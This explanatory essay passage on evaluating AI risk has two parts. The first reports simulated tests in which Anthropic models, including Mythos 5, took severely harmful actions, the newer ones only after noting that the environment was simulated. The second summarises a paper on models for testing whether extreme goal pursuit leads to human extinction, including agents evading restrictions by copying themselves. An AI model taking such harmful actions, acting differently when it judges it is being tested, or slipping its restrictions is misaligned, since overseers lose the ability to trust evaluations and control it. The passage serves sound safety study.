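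Anthropic also built a simulated version of the incident involving Mythos 5. That model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. The newer models took harmful actions only after saying that their environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

The incidents also show the risk of relying on tests that find no problems. Anthropic had tested its models before release, but never in a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The tests did not reveal that the models could misbehave this severely. Anthropic says that designing tests that give a representative picture of how a system will behave in use is an open research problem.

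### Simple models and human extinction

Some hypotheses about AI are too dangerous to test by waiting for a real case. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask which models could help evaluate the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true.

This hypothesis is hard to test with single examples because it is about "virtually any" goal. A toy agent whose goal leads to disaster does not show that nearly all goals would, and a harmless agent might be one of the few exceptions. Kovarik and colleagues therefore start from an argument for the hypothesis and ask what a model must contain to be informative about it.

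In their illustration, a rocket points directly at the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model that leaves out the Moon's motion cannot help evaluate this argument, however easy the model is to solve.

The argument for extinction starts from the claim that people cannot specify their values perfectly. An agent with a slightly wrong goal then has reason to use almost everything around it as a resource. Taken far enough, this destroys what humans need to survive, and a sufficiently powerful agent can get round any restrictions that people place on it. From these steps, Kovarik and colleagues derive conditions that an informative model must meet:

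- The things people care about must not be basic elements of the model. If the agent simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the modeller has assumed away the difficulty of specifying values.
- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be a way round the restrictions. For example, the agent might be able to copy itself or influence other agents that react flexibly.

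Each condition seems to make the model much more complicated. But to prove anything about what a powerful agent would do, experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies for its goals. They can do this for toy problems and some kinds of poker, but not for a simulation of the whole world. Models simple enough to analyse may therefore leave out what the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics behind such a risk, whether or not the risk is real.

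This difficulty is serious, but it may not be insurmountable. Simple rules can sometimes meet a demanding condition. In the Game of Life, for instance, a few rules about which squares on a grid are filled allow patterns that copy themselves. It is harder to see how a model could meet all the conditions and still allow proofs about the best strategies, but a model too complicated for such proofs might still be useful for experiments.

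Kovarik and colleagues also require that the modeller at least tried to make the model reasonably accurate, which conflicts directly with Grüne-Yanoff's position. The rules of chess, for example, are a good model of the game, but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms. By this standard, a minimal model is uninformative about the extinction hypothesis.

That is reasonable for a hypothesis about what nearly all goals would lead to, but a simple model can still refute a claim about a single step. Suppose someone argues that restricting an agent must also limit everything the agent brings about. A model in which the agent builds a copy of itself without the restriction is a counterexample. The model does not show that a real system could build such a copy, or that people would fail to stop it.
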